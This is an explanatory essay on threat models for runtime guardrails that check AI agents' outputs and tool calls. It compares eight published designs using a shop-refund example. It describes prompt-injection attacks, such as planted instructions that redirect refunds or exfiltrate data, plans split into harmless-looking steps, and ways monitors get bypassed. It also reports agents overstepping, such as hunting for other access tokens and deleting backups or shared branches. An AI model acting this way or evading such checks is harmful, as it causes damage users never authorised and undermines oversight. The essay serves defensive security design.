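# Threat models for runtime guardrails on AI outputs: who and what must be trusted

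## What a runtime guardrail does and what its threat model must say

A runtime guardrail is a check outside an AI model that allows, blocks, changes or holds the model's output before it takes effect. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas training tries to make the model itself behave well. The output may be text for a reader, the model's stated reasons for a choice, or a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, such as to send a message or move money. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts checks on both replies and tool calls as output guardrails.

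Models sometimes break the rules their operators give them. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five fairly small models on simulated customer-service work for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. The models carried out at least 33 tool calls that changed records in ways the written policy forbade when they had no guardrail, and none when they had one.

That result depends on the guardrail working, and a guardrail has several parts that can fail. A threat model is a written account of the failures and attackers the designer planned for, and of what the designer assumed.

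### One refund, from proposal to effect

Take a shop with an AI support assistant that reads customer tickets, writes replies and can issue refunds. The shop's policy has three rules:

1. No reply contains a full card number.
2. A refund above $200 needs human approval.
3. A refund goes only to the account on the order.

A customer reports that a $240 coat never arrived and asks for a refund to a different card from the one used to pay. The assistant's model reads the ticket and proposes a tool call that would refund $240 for the order to the new card. At this stage the call is only data. The shop's software intercepts it before it reaches the payment service, at what engineers call the enforcement point. The software then passes the call to the evaluator, the component that reads an output and a policy and returns a verdict.

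The evaluator needs the order record as well as the call to apply rule 3, because the call does not show which account paid for the coat. The two accounts differ, so the verdict is deny and the payment service never receives the request. The assistant tries again with the original account. Rule 3 now passes, but $240 is over the limit and nobody has approved it, so the verdict is hold. A supervisor reviews the case and approves it, and the enforcement point releases the call. The assistant then writes to tell the customer, and a separate check scans that reply for card numbers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this check as the last enforcement point before the text reaches the user, able to stop a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

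The five parts are the model, the policy, the evaluator, the enforcement point, and the data the evaluator reads. The data are easy to overlook. In Sankar and colleagues' retail case, an instruction planted in a tool's output leads the agent to try to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card, with a claim that the customer has already agreed. The guardrail ignores the claim and takes its facts from a snapshot of the shop's database and its own log of earlier events. It finds no confirmation and no such card on the account, so it denies the call. A genuine confirmation covers one exact proposal and works once. The guardrail also logs an admitted call before the tool runs, so that a single-use operation cannot happen twice while its outcome is unknown. In the coat example, the supervisor's approval of $240 therefore cannot cover a later request for $900, and a payment service that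 times out does not pay twice.

Some guardrails change an output instead of stopping it, for instance by masking most of a card number. The changed version is a new output, so it needs checking too. Sankar and colleagues, who built a search for small repairs to denied calls, require a repaired call to pass the same check as any other call.

### The verdict as a function

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give the simplest formal picture. A model turns a prompt *x* into an output *y*. The guardrail *G* turns that into what the user sees, *y′ = G(y)*, and a policy function *π* gives 1 for acceptable content and 0 for the rest. Two kinds of error follow:

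- the miss rate, *P(π(y′) = 1 | y′ is harmful)*
- the false alarm rate, *P(π(y′) = 0 | y′ is safe)*

Both are conditional probabilities, so a published miss rate of 5% means that the evaluator misses 5% of the replies that leak something, not 5% of all replies. If the assistant puts a card number in one reply out of 1,000, an evaluator with that miss rate lets through an average of one leak in every 20,000 replies. If an attacker can make the assistant leak every time, the same evaluator lets through one in every 20.

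A function of the output alone is enough for rule 1. It cannot express the other two, because an identical refund call is right for one order and wrong for another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a benchmark around this point: it pairs the same operation with valid and invalid authorisation and tests whether the guardrail's decision follows the difference. The fuller picture is therefore

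*v = E(P, a, o, H)*

where *P* is the policy, *a* the proposed output, *o* the evidence about the current state of the world, *H* the history of earlier events, and *v* the verdict. History matters for rule 2. If the shop means the $200 limit to apply to the total refunded on an order, the evaluator has to know about the $150 it let through yesterday.

Sankar and colleagues fill in the function for tool calls. Their policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the decision is

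allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no part of the evaluation failed)

In the shop, the permit allows the assistant to issue refunds. The requirements are that the account must match and that any refund over $200 must be approved. If a refund fails a requirement that applies to it, the guardrail blocks it, however broad the permit is.

The guardrail function has two values, allow and deny. *Kairos* (2026) argues for a third, which is to hold the action's effect. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody can specify fully in advance. A monitor that can only allow or deny must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. Holding the effect gives time to gather better evidence or consult a person.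 *ElephantBroker* (2026) suspends an action until a human supervisor handles it. *MAS-Guard* (2026) can run several checks on the same event and applies the most restrictive verdict.

*Tether* (2026) contrasts the two main options for the evaluator: a second language model that reviews proposed commands, and a formal monitor that applies explicit rules. A language model can return different verdicts on the same input, so in that case *E* is better read as giving a probability for each verdict.

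### What a threat model has to state

Arkko, writing about Internet protocols, says the purpose of a threat model is to outline what threats exist to help the designer. He adds that the Internet's 2003 threat model also ruled some threats out of scope. A usable threat model for a guardrail does both and has five elements. For the support assistant, they might read as follows.

| Element | Support assistant |
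|---|---|
| Assets | Customers' card numbers; the shop's money |
| Adversary | Anyone who can send a ticket, including customers with real orders |
| Adversary's powers | Can write any text and read the replies; cannot edit the policy, the order records or the approvals |
| Trusted parts | Policy author, evaluator, enforcement point, order database, the supervisor who approves refunds |
| Exclusions | A dishonest policy author; information that leaks through timing or error messages; floods of tickets meant to exhaust the evaluator |

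The row on powers usually determines how much the guarantee is worth. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which describes a policy language for agents, specifies an attacker who can place instructions in documents, messages or tool results. These instructions can influence which operations the agent chooses, their arguments and their order. The agent may call tools but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Almost any design would look good against a weaker attacker, such as one who can cause the model to make mistakes but cannot steer the arguments it passes to tools.

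A threat model can legitimately exclude some threats. *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, openly lists its non-goals. An unwritten exclusion is worse, because the shop's managers will assume that the guardrail covers that threat.

The table uses "trusted" in the security engineering sense, which is easy to misread. A trusted part is one that the guarantee relies on, so if the part fails, the guarantee fails. Engineers call a part "trustworthy" only when there is evidence that it will not fail, so a part can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. The full set of trusted parts is called the trusted computing base.

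Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues' system, for example, can require that a report go only to the address held in a designated directory. If someone compromises the directory so that it returns the wrong address, the monitor follows its rule correctly and sends the report to the wrong person. Human approval has the same weakness. The monitor checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it already, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well. Rule 2 therefore depends entirely on the shop's supervisor, even if that supervisor clicks "approve" on everything at the end of a long shift.

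A guardrail's evaluator is a trusted part that can be unreliable. Jing and colleagues found that many of the blocks they examined came from failed reviews, not correct denials. Repairing the format of the reviewers' answers restored usable decisions but changed which authorised requests got through. Counting blocked attacks would have overstated how well those guardrails worked.

Formal proof shrinks the trusted computing base but does not eliminate it. Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their evaluator's decisions match an independent definition of what a policy means. Their guarantee holds only if the evidence accurately reflects the real state of the system and every consequential call passes through the monitor. It is also relative to the policy as people wrote and reviewed it.

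### The reference monitor

The second of those conditions is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs to take over the machine, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do.

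Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the checking, each with a reason.

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

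The report applied these requirements to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of that code ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

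Guardrails face much the same problem. The support assistant is roughly in the position of Anderson's malicious user, because it has legitimate access to the refund tool and a stranger's ticket can influence how it uses that access. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies the three requirements to today's agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. An instruction in the assistant's prompt not to overpay is neither, because the model that has to obey it is under attack. Even outside the model, meeting all three requirements is hard. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor on every tool call, but concedes that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that an adversary can get around the simple text matcher at its core. The remaining requirement, smallness, is a clear problem for any evaluator that is itself a large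 language model.

As Anderson also made clear, the concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that the building and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. It also takes the list of permissions as given, so even a perfect reference monitor will enforce a bad list.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Two apply directly to guardrails.

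Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. For a guardrail, this means that every relevant output must pass through the evaluator. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so a shop that switches off its guardrail while restoring a database violates the principle. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. They classify an agent's actions as checked, bypassed or prevented. Prevented actions are those that another barrier, such as a network filter, blocks. If the support assistant can also run scripts, and a script can reach the payment service directly, the three rules apply only to refunds made through the official tool. The shop can route the scripts through the evaluator or cut off their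 access to the payment service.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority can change in between. *AgentBouncer* (2026) saves time this way by storing its language-model evaluator's decisions for the rest of an agent's run, and it can extend one "allow" to everything beneath a parent resource. Keeping decisions for only one run limits the damage from outdated ones, but a refund approved in the morning may still be wrong by the afternoon if the customer's bank has already reversed the charge.

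Practice has long lagged behind the principle of complete mediation. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while least privilege had become a staple of the profession.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system allows only what a rule permits. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If the shop forgets to permit a legitimate kind of refund, a customer complains and somebody fixes the policy. If it works from a list of forbidden refunds and leaves one out, it pays those refunds and normal use doesn't reveal the mistake.

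Designers must also choose what a guardrail does when its evaluator cannot reach a verdict because it has crashed or its data are missing. The guardrail fails closed if it denies the action in that case, and fails open if it allows it. Even a single rule can fail open unnoticed. Suppose the shop blocks refunds to any account marked as stolen, and the field for that mark is empty. An evaluator that treats the empty field as "not marked as stolen" will approve the refund. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by treating a missing value as an error rather than as false, and by denying the action whenever a relevant rule produces an error.

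Strict defaults also block legitimate work. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion did not fall in the telecom tasks, where the legitimate work needed no changes to records, so most of the loss probably comes from the missing permissions and little from the checking itself.

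### Three assumptions about the support assistant

Most published designs start from the same three assumptions, and for the shop they are easy to state.

We assume that the policy author is honest. Whoever wrote the three rules wanted to protect the customers and the shop, and did not deliberately leave a gap in order to collect refunds through it. The author may still have made mistakes, such as setting a limit too high or overlooking a case.

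The model's output may be hostile. A cleverly worded ticket may let its sender control what the assistant writes, so the shop treats each reply and each proposed refund as though the sender had written it. The shop treats the assistant's explanation that "the customer has already confirmed" the same way.

The evaluator is sound, meaning it returns "allow" only when the policy permits the output. For rule 1, it must recognise a full card number anywhere in a reply. For the other two rules, it must read the correct order and amount and a genuine approval, so the trusted computing base includes the order database and the approval system as well as the evaluator's own code. For its verdict to be binding, the payment service must reject any refund that the enforcement point has not released.

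## What published designs trust, distrust and leave out

Some published designs state their trust assumptions more carefully than others, and a buyer who compares only the headline claims will miss large differences. Eight designs show the range.

Four of the designs come wholly or mostly from companies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda Data, 2026) presents Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a proxy between an agent and the business software it uses. The proxy checks each request and removes protected data from the response. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam at Kamiwaza, 2026) proposes a single component, the reasoning plane, to rule on every action an agent plans. Existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data then carry out its rulings. *A Contract-Centered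 Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, most of them at PwC's AI centre in China, 2026) proposes turning each request into a contract that lists its permitted effects before anything runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in place of the user.

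Three more designs come from researchers mainly at universities and public bodies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that tracks which messages and files may have influenced an action and tests the action against logical rules. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for agents that acquire skills and write their own tools after deployment, in which a new tool brings no new permissions over existing resources. *Agentao*, the framework that openly lists its non-goals, comes from institutes of China's Ministry of Public Security and its police university. The remaining design is llmshieldr, an R package that scans text going into and out of a model. Its *Threat Model* sets out its limits.

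| Design | Trusted | Untrusted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBPE, Millstone and colleagues | Platform that identifies the agent; proxy; code that translates calls for the policy; owner of the data policy; the business software | Model and its prompt; text from tools; arguments the agent writes | Malicious policy authors; timing and cache side channels; probing to infer the policy; supply-chain attacks; compromise of platform or proxy; paths around the proxy |
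| Five-Plane, Tallam | Reasoning plane; identity provider; existing controls that carry out decisions | Users; retrieved content; tools; other agents; insiders with high authority | Model alignment; how hardware attestation is rooted; side channels; denial of service; compromise of the reasoning plane |
| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | Code that intercepts actions; tracking of influences; monitor; a policy that matches the user's intent | Agents; outside content; anything derived from untrusted sources | Unsafe actions the policy permits; policies that allow tampering with the monitor |
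| *Agentao* | Host application; enforcement mechanism; operating system | Tool outputs; outside content; plugin descriptions; the model's plans | Compromised host; attacks during model training; general jailbreak resistance; conduct of outside services after an authorised request |
| Agent libOS, Zhang | Runtime; human approver; tool providers within declared limits; Python interpreter; storage; operating system; database administrator | Model output; files; skills; generated code; remote responses | Changes to the model's plans; forwarding by a trusted recipient; encryption of stored data; a verified sandbox; undoing irreversible effects |
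| Contract-Centered Architecture, Liu and colleagues | Contract compiler; skill registry; policy evaluator; gates; attestation service | Model output; outside content; skill authors, in part | Broken isolation; forged attestation; harm from effects the policy authorises |
| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic | No formal list; by default the classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted | The agent's explanations and tool outputs, which the classifier never sees | No formal list; a warning against replacing careful human review of critical infrastructure |
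| llmshieldr | No formal list; relies on the model provider, dependencies and infrastructure | User text; retrieved documents; model output; tool calls | Compromise of provider, dependencies or infrastructure; tool authorisation; sandboxing; guaranteed detection of personal data; rate limits across machines |

### An untrusted model and a trusted checker

All eight designs check the model's output instead of relying on it, but they differ on why that output might be dangerous. *Agentao*'s threat model treats the language model as unreliable and open to manipulation by outsiders, but not as malicious. At the other extreme, *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats the model itself as the main adversary and assumes it has superhuman ability. Millstone and colleagues' guarantees are meant to hold whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model failure or an agent that pursues an ordinary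 task too far.

A fixed rule can ignore why an agent acted, because a refund to the wrong card breaks the shop's third rule whatever prompted it. The cause matters more when someone has to tune and test the evaluator. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the action in all four cases, but Anthropic tuned it to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing. None of the three test sets came from a model with goals of its own, so the classifier's miss rate for such a model is unknown.

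The choice of adversary also determines which attacks a designer has to defend against. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* includes an adversary that splits a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps. At the shop, that could mean two $120 refunds instead of one $240 refund. Tallam defends against this with rules that depend on what has already happened in the session. OBPE's released prototype cannot add up past refunds, but Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's production version can.

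Designers also differ on what the attacker knows. *Tether* assumes that the attacker knows the whole policy but cannot alter it. Millstone and colleagues exclude attempts to work out the policy by probing, so they do not claim to keep the $200 limit secret. That exclusion matters little if the rule is sound, because a customer who knows the limit still cannot get $240 without approval. It would matter a lot if the policy contained secrets, such as the signs of fraud that the shop looks for.

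Most of the designs distrust the model and trust the checker. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* describes its stance as pessimism about the model's reasoning and optimism about the isolated part that verifies it. The trusted parts always include whatever intercepts the action and whatever judges it.

The length of a design's list of trusted components is a poor guide to the size of its trusted computing base. Palumbo and colleagues name three components for FORGE. Zhang names many more, including the Python interpreter and anyone with direct access to the database, who could alter the system's records. He also includes the software behind the graphical interface if the operator turns the interface on. But FORGE also needs an operating system and somewhere to store its rules, and an attacker who controlled either could defeat it, so Zhang's list is longer mostly because it is more complete.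 It would also be more useful to the shop's security staff because it names the accounts and machines they have to protect.

Some trusted components are themselves language models. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists this as a limitation, since two of its classifiers sit inside its trusted computing base, and its designers ask whether fixed checks could replace one of them. Anthropic's design also trusts its classifier, though Anthropic does not use the term "trusted computing base". Many actions never reach that classifier. Claude Code can edit files inside the project directory without a classifier call, on the grounds that people can review those edits through version control. For these edits, the design relies on a person to read the changes later, which may not happen.

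The designs disagree most about whether to trust the tools that carry out a request. Millstone and colleagues trust the business software to do what the request describes. Tallam lists compromised tools among the adversaries, including tools that return false results or do more than their stated function. If someone took over the shop's payment service, OBPE's guarantee would no longer apply, whereas Tallam at least counts the case as one to defend against. Both also use the word "connector", but with different meanings. Millstone and colleagues mean the code inside the guardrail that turns a call into terms the policy can use, and they have to trust it. Tallam means a link to a company system, which an attacker may control.

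Two designs make finer distinctions about trust. Liu and colleagues treat the author of a skill, a packaged procedure for the agent, as "semi-trusted". The system knows who the author is and can hold that person accountable, but does not assume that the skill is correct or harmless. Zhang trusts a human operator's decision to approve an action, but assumes that an adversary may control the free text people type. For example, a supervisor could release a refund by clicking to approve it, but the system would not treat a comment typed beside it as authorization.

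Every design depends on its policy, but most threat models include little about who writes it. Millstone and colleagues trust the data owner, whose limits other policy authors can only tighten, and explicitly exclude malicious policy authors. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy matches what the user wants, which excludes both dishonest and careless policy authors. *AgentCap* (2026) includes tools for reviewing policies, but its designers state that no amount of tooling compensates for a policy that permits too much. In *Sapien* (2026), the trusted policy author is a second language model that never sees untrusted content. Tallam's adversaries include insiders who misuse legitimate authority, but he does not say whether the person who writes the policy can be one of them.

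### Three kinds of exclusion

A threat can fall outside a guarantee because the designers leave it to another layer, reduce it without promising to stop it, or never mention it. The shop would need to respond differently in each case.

Some designs rely on other layers for part of their security. Tallam leaves side channels to classical systems security and relies on device controls to supply hardware attestation. Liu and colleagues assume that the platform isolates running programs from one another. *Tether* treats attacks on the operating system kernel and sandbox escapes as out of scope, as does most work on sandboxing.

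Delegating a threat to another layer is reasonable if that layer exists and handles the threat. The shop can check the isolation its cloud provider offers. Side channels are harder to delegate, because the provider can limit what one tenant's programs learn from another's use of shared hardware, but it can't control how long the shop's own guardrail takes to deny a refund. If that delay reveals something about the shopper, only the people who build or run the guardrail can fix it.

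llmshieldr shows how much a design may leave to others. It scans the arguments of tool calls, but it does not decide whether a tool call is authorised. If the shop installed this package and nothing else, it would have partial protection for its first rule, on card numbers, and no enforcement of its rules on approval and matching accounts. The documentation openly says as much, and describes the package as one layer in a broader design.

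Some designs partly mitigate a threat without guaranteeing protection against it. Tallam excludes denial of service, in which an attacker exhausts a system's resources, but notes that network rate limits give partial protection. Millstone and colleagues include in scope, as a remaining risk, the possibility that an agent may infer hidden data from the results of permitted queries. They measured an example but do not claim to prevent this leak. They also distinguish removing a whole field, which keeps that value out of that response, from searching free text for sensitive patterns, which is best effort.

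llmshieldr's documentation gives this category its own heading, "Partially Covered". One entry is prompt injection in disguised text. The package normalises unusual characters and looks for hidden text and encoded payloads, but its documentation asks for a larger set of adversarial tests before anyone treats this as robust. Its protection against overuse is also partial. The package can reserve part of a budget of tokens or requests before a call and return it if the call fails, but it does not coordinate limits across machines. If the shop ran four servers, each with its own limit of 1,000 requests an hour, an attacker could make 4,000.

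Limits on resource use do not guarantee that a system will stay available. *Agentao* lists the availability of files, credentials and outside services among the things to protect, alongside their confidentiality and integrity, "to the extent possible under the host's policy". Its main loop also stops after a set number of rounds, which limits how long one request can keep the agent busy. But its table of representative threats omits request floods, and the paper claims no formal guarantee of any kind. Zhang goes somewhat further by making a resource budget one of the conditions for every operation. This limits what one agent can consume through the system, but it does not show that the system would keep answering if many agents or users overloaded it together.

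**Not mentioned.** In these eight threat models, only Millstone and colleagues name malicious policy authors. Only they and Tallam name side channels, and only Tallam names denial of service as an excluded threat. The shop can't tell from the other threat models whether those designs can handle these attacks.

When a threat model doesn't mention an attack, it is easier to tell whether the design covers it if the designers have defined the attacker's goal. Palumbo and colleagues say that their adversary wants an unauthorised action to execute. Leaking a secret through the timing of a denial involves no such action, so FORGE's guarantees don't cover it, even though the threat model doesn't mention timing. Agentao's broader aims include keeping credentials confidential, so a reader might expect protection against every way a credential could leak. Its list of non-goals doesn't make clear whether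 that is intended.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) considers a case that the threat models of FORGE and auto mode do not discuss, in which an attacker delays a workflow after the agent has seen a valid approval. For example, the shop's supervisor might withdraw approval of a refund while the payment is waiting in a queue. The earlier verdict is then out of date, as with the remembered checks that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, so the design checks again when the effect takes place. It covers ordinary delays as well as deliberate ones. The paper excludes any fact that the policy does not check, as every rule-based design does in practice.

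### Stated goals and released software

A threat model can set requirements that the available software does not meet. Millstone and colleagues set a strict goal for held calls, which the shop needs for refunds over $200. The call must wait on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and the approval must apply only to that exact request. Their released prototype can hold a call so that nothing reaches the business software, but it cannot resume the call after approval. Its stored record omits parts of the original request, including the query parameters and headers.

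According to the paper, Redpanda's production system also ties each approval to the exact request, the person who decided and the policy version, and keeps a lasting log. None of the paper's measurements come from that system. Redpanda has a commercial interest in the design, and outsiders cannot inspect the private version, so the shop would have to trust the vendor's account of approvals or test them itself. The paper helpfully labels each feature as released or production-only, so readers can easily see which ones they cannot inspect.

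Tallam's evidence has a similar limit. He argues through worked examples that the architecture blocks seven kinds of threat, including chains of permitted steps that add up to a leak. He tested only the core of the policy engine, which handled delegated permissions correctly in every trial and reached decisions in microseconds. He leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work. Liu and colleagues tested less of their system, only a small model of its data access rules. The model matched its specification on all 1,024 combinations of artificial faults. This is evidence that the code follows the specification, but they say it does not measure safety in production.

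### Two meanings of "unsafe action"

FORGE and auto mode both block unsafe actions before they run. Palumbo and colleagues give an example of an attack that both are meant to stop. A user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary back. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file and tries to email an outside address.

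FORGE applies a rule that amounts to this:

deny(*a*) if *a* sends data outside ∧ *a* is tainted ∧ *a* carries a secret

An action is tainted if untrusted input may have influenced it, directly or through a chain of earlier events. The monitor traces secrets the same way. The email depends on both the supplier's document and the internal file, so all three conditions hold. FORGE therefore blocks it every time, regardless of the model's explanation, as long as the monitor intercepts the email and somebody has labelled the file as sensitive.

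Auto mode instead uses a classifier that receives the user's request and the attempted command, but not the document or the agent's reasoning. The classifier decides whether the user authorised sending that data to that address. It would probably block the email too, since Anthropic designed it to stop data from going to places the user never named. But it isn't guaranteed to, and in Anthropic's own test the full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

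Auto mode is meant to block some actions that FORGE's email rule does not cover. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. FORGE's email rule does not apply, because the deletion sends nothing outside, so the decision depends on the operator's default. If the default is to allow, the branches are deleted even though FORGE's guarantee still holds.

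FORGE defines an unsafe action as one that the written policy forbids, while auto mode defines it as one that the user did not authorise or that could do serious damage. FORGE's guarantee is firm but covers only what the policy's author thought of, and Palumbo and colleagues say that it excludes unsafe actions the policy permits. Auto mode can catch an action that no specific rule covers, but it can also mistake a loosely worded request for consent, which Anthropic found in most of the misses it examined.

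If an operator required both checks to pass, the classifier's mistakes could not weaken FORGE's guarantee, because an extra check can only block more actions. The combination would also block more legitimate work, and the classifier alone would still decide whether to allow actions that no rule forbids.

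## Treating the model's output as untrusted

FORGE and auto mode define unsafe actions differently, but both can block an action without knowing why the agent attempted it. This is useful because outsiders often cannot determine the reason.

### Four causes of the same refund

Anthropic identifies four causes of dangerous agent actions, which differ in what the agent has understood and whose goal it pursues. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged incident, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Planted instructions redirect the agent to an attacker's task, and a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic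 described auto mode, it said it was not seeing this last cause in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

Any of the four could lead the support assistant to try to refund $240 to a card that isn't on the order. It might be placating an angry customer, confusing two orders, following a planted instruction or serving some aim of its own. The call is the same in every case, so the shop's third rule blocks it and the evaluator doesn't have to identify the cause.

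This approach catches actions that break a rule even when the model conceals its bad intentions, but it misses bad intentions revealed in the model's reasoning if the actions look harmless. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring a model's reasoning as a complement to checks on its actions.

The cause of a blocked action matters more after the denial. Auto mode tells the agent why it blocked the action and instructs it to find a safer route. An agent that made an honest mistake can use that information. When Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three did slightly worse. But a hijacked agent can use the same information to plan its next attempt. To limit this, auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and calls in a person, or ends the process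 if nobody is available.

### An unreliable source or an adversarial one

A designer who doesn't know what causes bad outputs still has to decide how bad they might be. *Agentao* treats the language model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand the policy, overgeneralise or follow a planted instruction. Palumbo and colleagues make no assumptions about an agent's reasoning and allow for adversarial behaviour. Their threat model also covers an attacker who takes over one agent and uses it to make another do something unauthorised.

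Both systems intercept tool calls and check them against rules, so the difference is easiest to see where the rules have a gap. In *Agentao*'s decision procedure, a call to a known tool that matches no rule goes to the user if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise runs. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit but forgets to write a rule for it or mark it as needing confirmation. An unreliable assistant will occasionally issue credit by mistake, while an adversarial one will look for such a gap and use it repeatedly. FORGE has the same gap if its operator sets the default to allow.

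The two models of the source also call for different tests:

- For an unreliable source, the quantity to estimate is *Pr*(output is unsafe) × *Pr*(evaluator allows it | it is unsafe), measured over typical outputs.
- For an adversarial source, the question is whether the adversary can produce any output that is both unsafe and allowed.

An adversary can raise both probabilities in the first expression by making the model misbehave constantly and choosing outputs that the evaluator misses. An average over typical outputs is therefore a poor guide to what happens under attack.

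Anthropic's tests of auto mode mostly measure averages. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees' agents, the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A third set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, comes closer to an adversarial test, and the pipeline missed 5.7% of them. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 16% of the time, and 20 attempts 69% of the time. An attacker who learns from each denial should do better than that.

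A rule evaluator can offer a guarantee that covers even outputs no tester thought of. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action denied by FORGE never runs, but only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. An adversarial tester should therefore examine those two conditions first.

Their measurements do not show what happens in the worst case either. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in tool results, adding FORGE to a simpler defence that repeats the user's request reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every attack followed one standard pattern, and another pattern might give a different figure, so the claim about all possible outputs rests on the argument about rules.

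### How often agents overstep without an attacker

Average rates can also mislead when there is no attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents exceed their authority on harmless tasks. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish, project files and an old backup with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agent products in this example deleted the backup.

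They call an operation *op* overeager if

*op* ∉ *A* ∧ (*op* changes something ∨ *op* reads a sensitive location)

where *A* is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An agent that considers deleting the backup and then leaves it alone does not count.

To find out how much the wording of the request matters, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had consented to. With that statement, Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company, overstepped in none of the scenarios. Without it, the agent overstepped in 13 (17.1%). In the same product, removing the statement raised the rate for Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 from 3.9% to 15.8%.

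The jump from 0.0% to 17.1% probably overstates the usual effect. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound for a sensitive group of tasks. When they also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect of the consent statement for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Results on the small set also varied between runs of the experiment, with a third model overstepping in 21.1% of the shorter prompts in one run and 6.6% in another. A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring were not overeager. These false alarms all came from one type of scenario.

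The product made a larger and steadier difference. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average than Claude Code, so its lower rate did not come from doing less. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

None of these runs used a permission classifier such as auto mode, so the rates measure the bad proposals a guardrail would have to handle. They also show how a developer could overestimate a model's safety. A shop whose test prompts spell out the assistant's limits might see almost no bad proposals, then many more once customers write their own tickets.

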